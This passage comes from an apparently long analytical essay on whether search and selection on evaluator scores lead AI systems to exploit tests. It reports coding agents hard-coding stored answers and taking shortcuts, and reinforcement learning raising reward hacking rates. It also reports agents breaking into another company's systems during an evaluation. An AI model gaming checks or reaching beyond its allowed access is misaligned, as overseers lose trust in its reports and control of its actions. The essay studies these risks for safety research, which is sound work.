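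Random changes might produce an empty list, but they would almost never produce a 2,900-line table of correct answers, as the language model did. A model that understands the task can find more elaborate exploits, as well as better honest solutions. The scaffold contributed the selection step, discarding a partly working compiler in favour of one that did not work at all.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records could not handle columns that came from joining two tables. No visible test combined grouping with a join. This is an unintended solution in the sense used so far, but it looks much more like unfinished work than cheating.

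### Models that already exploit tests

The language models in these scaffolds may have already learned to exploit tests through earlier reinforcement learning that rewarded them for passing tests. If so, their cheating inside a scaffold would be weak evidence that the scaffold's search was dangerous.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a Xiaomi model, says that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward hacking and that the model's developers saw a tendency towards it in early experiments. A typical task was to fix a known fault in a published program. Some agents downloaded the fix that the program's developers had already released, which passed the tests without showing that the agent could find the fault. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark in which reinforcement learning after a model's initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

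Coding agents exploit tests even without an outer search. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent worked for up to ten minutes in a folder that held most of the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could read or edit both. No scaffold compared several solutions and kept the best.

On the 145 problems with clear instructions, OpenAI's Codex wrote stored answers into its solution 0.7% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Code did so 2.1% of the time, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. Claude Code also took shortcuts on 20.7% of these problems. For example, it solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all the large ones, because 0 was usually right.

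The other nine problems had faulty tests, and the agents stored answers on between two and four of them. One problem had an enormous number of correct answers when the input was 1, but the test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1). An agent could hardly pass that test without copying the answer, so the faulty tests explain these cases as much as the agents do.

The agents in this experiment still did some searching of their own, since they could run the tests, see which ones failed and try again. Removing the outer search leaves this inner loop in place. Gabor and colleagues suggest that Claude Code may have taken more shortcuts because it made many small edits and so kept getting reminders that its solution was failing.

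*SpecBench* offers a rough way to separate the two. One of its scaffolds, Linear, asks the agent to keep improving a single program and returns the last version, whatever its score. The other two use the visible score to decide which versions to build on or keep. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three scaffolds. With other agents, the ranking of the scaffolds varied, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method mattered less than the model's capability. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from agents working towards tests they can see, whether or not a scaffold selects among the results.

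Outside selection can still turn a rare exploit into a common one. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts at a problem would have about a 50% chance of including at least one with stored answers at Codex's average rate of 0.7%, and about an 88% chance at Claude Code's rate of 2.1%. These figures are only a rough guide because attempts are not independent in practice and some problems are much more tempting than others.

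Selection on a score doesn't always encourage cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote an agent's scaffold and selected versions by a numerical score. The researchers gave agents from different stages of the search 38 kernel tasks from outside the benchmark used for selection. The original agent hacked its reward on 55% of them, a later version on 39% and a still later one on 32%. A human-designed agent did so on 39%.

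The difference between 39% and 32% is only three of 38 tasks and may well be chance. The experiment also tested habits agents carried over to new tasks. It does not show that selecting kernels by speed is safe, and the last agent still hacked nearly a third of the tasks. But it counts against the idea that any selection on a grade must make agents cheat more.

The digital evolution searches used random mutations, so earlier training cannot explain the exploits they found. Selection can therefore be enough to produce exploits. The experiments with language models are closer to what developers do today, but they don't show how many of the exploits the same scaffold would have found with a model that had only learned to imitate people.

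### Whether repairing the evaluator is enough

In some cases one repair solved the problem. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The program always alternated food with poison, so networks evolved that ate every other item regardless of what it was. This strategy stopped working when the researchers randomised the order.

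Other repairs led to a new exploit. Peter Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures, made of blocks, that could jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that stood still. So he instead scored how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. The search then produced creatures with a heavy head on top of a long pole, which scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping, by toppling over and swinging their feet into the air.

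Ofria needed three attempts to stop organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After he varied the inputs in his test environment, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the main population. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each family line and eliminating, as they ran, any organisms that would otherwise have replicated faster than their ancestors.

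Ofria's last repair worked because it measured the replication he cared about where it happened, while his earlier repairs had only improved a test that sampled it. Random ordering worked in the food experiment for a similar reason, because it removed the only regularity that let a network succeed without learning. Krcah's second score, by contrast, was still only a proxy for jumping.

Adding more tests does not always help. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. They argue that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, and may backfire when the work is too difficult for it.

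People can miss a requirement even when they use a very large set of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line compiler under constant human supervision, and the compiler passed all of the more than 900 test programs used to check it, a collection that compiler developers rely on. On *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with the 55 points typical of agents working alone. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. A compiler is supposed to reject these, but the 900 programs were all valid, so they did not test for this. Nobody had cheated, and the supervisors were not careless.

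A separate check after the search can catch some of what the evaluator misses. In *EVILGENIE*, every solution with stored answers to a clear problem failed at least one hidden test, but three solutions that used shortcuts passed them all. Language-model judges did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution as cheating and, as far as Gabor and colleagues know, missed no real cases. They had only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems, and they warn that larger programs are probably harder to judge.

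A check works best if the search never selects on its result. If a programmer puts the check inside the search loop, flawed solutions that pass it gain an advantage over those that fail, as Armstrong argued about filters in general. Keeping the check outside the loop but rerunning the search until something passes creates the same problem on a smaller scale. To keep the check informative, the programmer has to accept some failures and investigate them.

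Repair also depends on somebody noticing the exploit. An average speed-up of 100 times, or a score that a theorem rules out, looks suspicious. An exploit that made a kernel appear 5% faster would look like a normal improvement, so nobody would repair the evaluator. The exploits that people report are therefore likely to be the more obvious ones, and a long list of successful repairs is weak evidence of how many exploits remain.

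### Wrong results and actions on live systems

In most of these cases, the harm was a wrong result, such as a false mathematical record or a useless compiler. Such results waste people's time and could do more damage if somebody relied on them, but people can throw them away. That fits the claim that moving the search outside the model leaves a finished output for people to inspect.

A scaffold that searches over programs weakens this protection, because the evaluator has to run a program to score it. The GenProg candidate deleted files during scoring, before anyone could look at its code. If those files had belonged to a customer, rejecting the candidate would not have restored them. People who run such searches therefore use a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer where a program can do little harm, as Zhang and colleagues did for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

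Isolation matters more and is harder when the candidates are agents that can take many steps and reach a network. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group METR reported that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

An agent with that kind of access can look for weaknesses in the evaluator by acting on other people's computers. Repairing the evaluator afterwards would make the next score more accurate, but it would not undo a break-in. Even a perfect evaluator would not reliably prevent such actions, because an agent may look for a loophole that doesn't exist. Designers therefore have to restrict what the agent can reach during the search, separately from deciding how to score the result.

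## Can weak search produce impressive results?

People who worry about what a search will find can repair the evaluator, restrict what the candidates can reach, or search less. Searching less helps only if some amount of search is enough to find useful solutions but too little to find dangerous ones.

### Armstrong's safe range

Armstrong guessed that a thousand random worlds would be too few to include a good one, and that finding one would take at least a trillion. Whether searching a trillion is safe depends on how rare the deceptive worlds are. In a discussion of his essay, he supposed that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world or a marketing world. Searching 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds would then almost certainly turn up an acceptable world and no deceptive one.

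More generally, let a be the fraction of candidates that are acceptable and d the fraction that are deceptive, and suppose that a deceptive candidate always wins if the search includes one. A search of n random candidates then succeeds if it includes an acceptable candidate and no deceptive ones. When a and d are small, the chance of this is about

(1 − e⁻ᵃⁿ) × e⁻ᵈⁿ.

On Armstrong's figures, a search of 10¹⁰¹ draws fails to find an acceptable world about once in 22,000 runs and finds a deceptive one about once in 10¹⁹. The search becomes useful at about 332 bits and dangerous at about 399 bits, so the safe range is about 66 bits wide.

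The width depends only on the ratio of acceptable to deceptive candidates. The table gives the chance of a good result at the best possible n, and the chance if the searcher takes the first candidate that passes inspection, assuming that all acceptable and deceptive candidates pass and no others do.

| Acceptable candidates per deceptive one | Keeping the top scorer | Taking the first to pass |
|---|---|---|
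| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 91% |
| 100 | 95% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 99.9% |

The range therefore closes gradually as deceptive candidates become more common relative to acceptable ones. This can happen because the evaluator is easy to fool, because whatever generates the candidates is trying to pass, or because the searcher asks for something more difficult, which makes acceptable candidates rarer but leaves deceptive ones as common as before.

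A safe range can also require more draws than anyone could make. Nobody will ever draw 10¹⁰¹ random worlds, for example, because the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Weak search is useful only if acceptable candidates are common enough to find in a feasible number of draws.

One of Armstrong's readers doubted that the range has an upper limit. The highest-scoring world could be as good as an average acceptable one, even if it isn't the best. If score and quality were unrelated among the acceptable worlds, more searching would do no harm. The best-of-n experiments partly support the reader, since only some evaluators gave the extreme scores to bad candidates.

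### What a good base distribution contributes

Imitation can make acceptable candidates common enough for weak search to find. In Byrnes's partly invented example of a difficult proof, imitation raises the chance that a draw is correct from 10⁻⁵⁰ to one in 1,000. Selection would need about 10⁵⁰ draws from the untrained model but only a few thousand from the imitator. Suppose that one in a billion of the imitator's outputs exploits a bug in the proof checker. Then 99.3% of 5,000-draw batches would contain a correct proof, and about one batch in 200,000 would contain an exploit.

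Imitation widens the safe range only if it increases the frequency of good candidates by a larger factor than that of bad ones. This is plausible for most tasks, since people mostly write honest proofs and programs. But a language model also produces elaborate exploits that random changes would almost never reach, such as the "compiler" that looked up stored answers. A better generator can therefore lower both limits, which may make the safe range easier to reach without making it much wider.

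### Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early measurement of how much selection can add. A language model was given problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-bench programming test. With one attempt at each problem, it solved 15.9%. With 250 attempts at each, it solved 56% at least once. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. So choosing one attempt out of 250, which is about 8 bits of selection, would lift a mediocre model past the best single-attempt system, provided something could recognise the successful attempts.

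The gains came slowly, though. Brown and colleagues found that, on many tasks, the share of problems solved grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. If every SWE-bench problem had been equally difficult, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. But 44% remained unsolved, so the model had little or no chance of solving many of the problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of sampling with reinforcement learning. They tested base models, which have mostly learned to predict text, and versions of those models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. For each model they measured pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

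The trained models did better with a single answer, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts at a problem. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more likely to find solutions already within their reach, while slightly reducing the range of problems they could solve. Training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning did extend the small model's range.

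A paper from this month found a similar pattern with newer models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. These are the percentages solved:

| Answers sampled (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 |
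| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

When the base model gave four answers to each problem and a perfect checker picked a correct one if there was one, it solved slightly more problems than the trained model did with one answer. By that comparison, the training improved results about as much as two bits of selection.

The tie at 256 answers is weaker evidence, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guesser would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time, and the base model's answers were more varied. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same trend in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely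 to pass the tests.

Neither study provides much evidence about problems far beyond a base model's abilities. If 1,024 samples contain no correct answer, we can be 95% confident only that each sample's chance of being correct is below about 0.3%. A pass@k experiment of that size can't distinguish a chance of one in a million from 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the figure Byrnes gives as a sign that training has changed a model greatly. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the longest reinforcement learning runs at leading companies may have different effects.

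### Sampling without a checker

Pass@k requires something that can recognise the right answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) removes that requirement by scoring answers with the base model's own probabilities. If the model assigns probability p(x) to a complete answer x, the method is designed to sample answers in proportion to p(x)ᵅ, with α greater than one. When α is 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

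Raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power differs from doing so for each next word, which is a common setting on language models. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first opening has a 60% probability and leads to ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a 6% probability. The second has a 40% probability and leads to only one continuation. If the probabilities of the opening words are raised to the fourth power, the model chooses the first opening 84% of the time. If the probabilities of complete answers are raised to the fourth power instead, it chooses the second opening 99.5% of the time, because that opening's only answer has a 40% probability and every other answer has 6%.

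There are too many possible answers to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites an answer from some chosen point to the end and accepts or rejects each new version according to its probability. This search does not check whether answers are correct, so there is no test to exploit, though it can favour a mistake to which the model assigns a high probability.

Karan and Du reported that a single answer chosen this way was about as good as one from a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. Several papers built on the result. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a way to sample from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses the rewriting on the few points where the model is unsure how to continue. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) cites growing evidence that reinforcement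 learning mainly concentrates a model's sampling on reasoning it could already produce.

Zhang and colleagues got much less from the method. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it raised Qwen3-4B from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Across three models, it recovered 18% to 27% of reinforcement learning's improvement. On the harder AIME problems, it did no better than always choosing the most likely next token. The tests limited responses to 8,192 tokens, and more responses ended in repetition or without an answer when using this method, so it might do better with a different setup.

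They then let the base model write each answer, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%.

But 4% of a long answer is still many tokens. In 38 successful answers to problems the base model had failed 16 times, Zhang and colleagues found 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text, or about 239 per answer. The base model ranked a different token higher each time, so it gave each borrowed one a probability of at most a half. For an answer with 239 borrowed tokens, its chance of picking all the same ones was therefore at most 2⁻²³⁹. About three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording, and many probably had no effect on the answer.

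### Two readings of the sampling results

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes cites work by Karan and Du and by Yue and colleagues to support his view that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. On this reading, very little search is needed because the base model already has most of the ability, and two bits of selection are too few to find anything it would almost never write.

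If selection can find the same correct answers as reinforcement learning, it can presumably also find the same wrong answers when the checker is faulty. Gao and colleagues' experiment is some evidence for this, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning had similar effects on quality at equal proxy scores. Someone who replaces training with sampling to avoid reward hacking may still get it.

These readings are compatible because they concern different risks. Best-of-4 can pick an answer that the checker wrongly accepts, but it cannot make any answer more than four times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning gave a similar improvement in accuracy while changing the model's text by hundreds of bits. Nobody selected most of those changes individually, and some could carry over to other tasks. Selection therefore looks safer than training for an equal gain in accuracy, mainly because it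 changes the model's text much less.

This advantage depends on having a good checker whenever someone uses the model. Training needs a checker only until it ends, and the trained model can then answer questions that nobody can check. This gives developers a strong practical reason to keep using training.

### How much search AlphaEvolve used

AlphaEvolve's tasks are a harder test than competition problems because nobody knew the best possible answers to many of them. According to Quanta Magazine, it made small improvements on the best known solutions to 23 of the 67 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on eight.

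AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples from a language model, whereas FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions. FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones, while AlphaEvolve benefited from the strongest available. A better base distribution seems to have replaced about 10 bits of search, which corresponds to the roughly thousandfold drop in samples. However, AlphaEvolve also gave its models much more information and let them rewrite whole files instead of a single function, so the better models explain only part of the drop.

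Georgiev and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running AlphaEvolve with a cheap model and an expensive one on the same fairly easy problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions.

The number of samples leaves out most of the search, though, because the programs did their own searching. If each looked through a million candidates, a thousand programs would consider a billion. Each program also started from the best solution so far, so selection accumulated from round to round. The team first considered having the model write programs that construct a solution directly. When candidates could be scored quickly, they found it hard to compete with the number that ordinary search can try, so they had the model write search programs instead. AlphaEvolve is therefore evidence that a good model can direct a large search,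 and much weaker evidence that a small search is enough. The large search was fairly safe because its candidates were mathematical objects, although it still found loopholes in the evaluators.

People also supplied some of the improbability. One task was to find a small set of points with a certain geometric property in a grid of q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about q log q points. The mathematicians then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more when q is large. They didn't tell it how, but it soon found ways to do so. Georgiev and colleagues say the system always did much better with a user who was an expert on the problem.

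The results are impressive in a limited way. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians, told Quanta Magazine that an expert working for a few months might have obtained any one of them. He said the team got comparable results in a day or two, without being experts in many of the fields. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

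Some later results came closer to a new insight. In October 2025, mathematicians ran AlphaEvolve overnight on a question about the ways of reordering a set of items, looking for examples that made a particular quantity large. The program it wrote led them to high-dimensional cubes that had gone unnoticed in a structure mathematicians had studied for 50 years. Nobody had asked for cubes, which shows that an unintended solution can be welcome. But AlphaEvolve's score did not measure whether the discovery was interesting, so the mathematicians had to recognise that themselves.

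Quanta Magazine also describes a much smaller search. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a question from 1983 about whether a widely used optimisation method always settles on an answer. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs that contained some useful steps. Ryu checked each proof, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. One person cannot read millions of proofs, so this was a weak search with a very good evaluator. However, ChatGPT had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so a small search at the end does not mean the whole process used little optimisation.

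### The sealed box

Byrnes's standard for impressive results is much higher. He asks us to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To pass, they must make scientific and technological progress comparable to what humans have made since 30,000 BC. Humans made that progress without training data from outside, and Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them could not.

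In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that the box has to update the models' weights, because whole new fields would not fit usefully into a context window. It also has to choose new ideas by some ground truth about results, because mistakes would pile up if the models kept whatever seemed right to them. Choosing ideas this way amounts to giving the box an objective to maximise. Over centuries, in his view, almost all the training comes from this process, which dilutes the decency that the models learned by imitating people. He concludes that any box that passes the test either starts with ruthless agents or creates them while it runs.

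One commenter accepted that the weights would need updating but rejected the claim about dilution. Developers could make character training a fixed part of every update. If it made up 10% of the training data in each round, it would still make up 10% after a thousand rounds, however much new science the models had learned. The commenter also suggested that the models could check each update against their existing character, much as people interpret new experiences in light of their values. People set themselves difficult goals, learn from how well they did, and often notice when success has harmed something they care about. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that this would produce decent AIs, but was less confident about superintelligence.

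A fixed share answers the dilution argument if dilution is only a matter of quantity, but it does not settle which lessons the model follows when character and results conflict. Self-checking also has the weakness that Byrnes sees in self-taught science, because the judge changes along with what it judges. If each round preserved 99% of a model's good judgement about character, and the losses compounded, only 37% would remain after 100 rounds. Because the box is sealed, people outside could not correct the drift.

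The same commenter pointed out that people also learn from surprising observations. This kind of learning isn't imitation, and it doesn't obviously involve pursuing an outcome. For example, a model can compare its forecasts with the actual weather without having a goal for the weather. That would give the box some ground truth about facts. Byrnes would presumably reply that something still has to decide which questions to study and which plans to try, and that predictions alone don't determine this.

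Another commenter observed that humans have passed the test and are mostly not ruthless, and suggested that a model might learn both their process for inventing things and their social instincts by imitation. Byrnes doubts that imitation would capture the process. He thinks a model that studied a thousand people learning a branch of mathematics over a month would know the mathematics and the usual misconceptions, but not how to learn an entirely new subject as they did. He agrees that the human example strongly suggests a safe design exists, but says nobody knows how to build one.

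The test is therefore a fairly good reason to think that open-ended progress needs selection by results, but a weaker reason to think that such selection must end in ruthlessness. It also shows why this selection could not stay weak. Choosing the best of 1,000 attempts takes about 10 bits of selection, so a field that builds on 100 ideas in turn, each chosen this way, reflects about 1,000 bits.

### Useful work outside the box

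Most useful work does not have to pass this test. Ryu needed one proof, and he could check it. A programmer who wants a faster program, or a doctor who wants a review of the evidence on iron supplements, can start from existing knowledge and look at the result before using it. Each of these people acts as a judge who does not change with each round of the search, which the sealed box lacks.

Weak search is most promising when the model already gives a good answer at least once in a few thousand attempts and someone can reliably recognise it. Competition mathematics and some programming meet both conditions. When good answers are much rarer, people have to use a larger search, as AlphaEvolve's designers did, or improve the model, which today usually means more training on results. When nobody can recognise a good answer, more sampling does not help.

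As models improve, more tasks should need only a little search, but people will also be tempted to attempt harder ones. A lab that can match last year's results with four samples may use the compute it saves to draw a million samples on an unsolved problem, where it has much less idea what a deceptive answer would look like.
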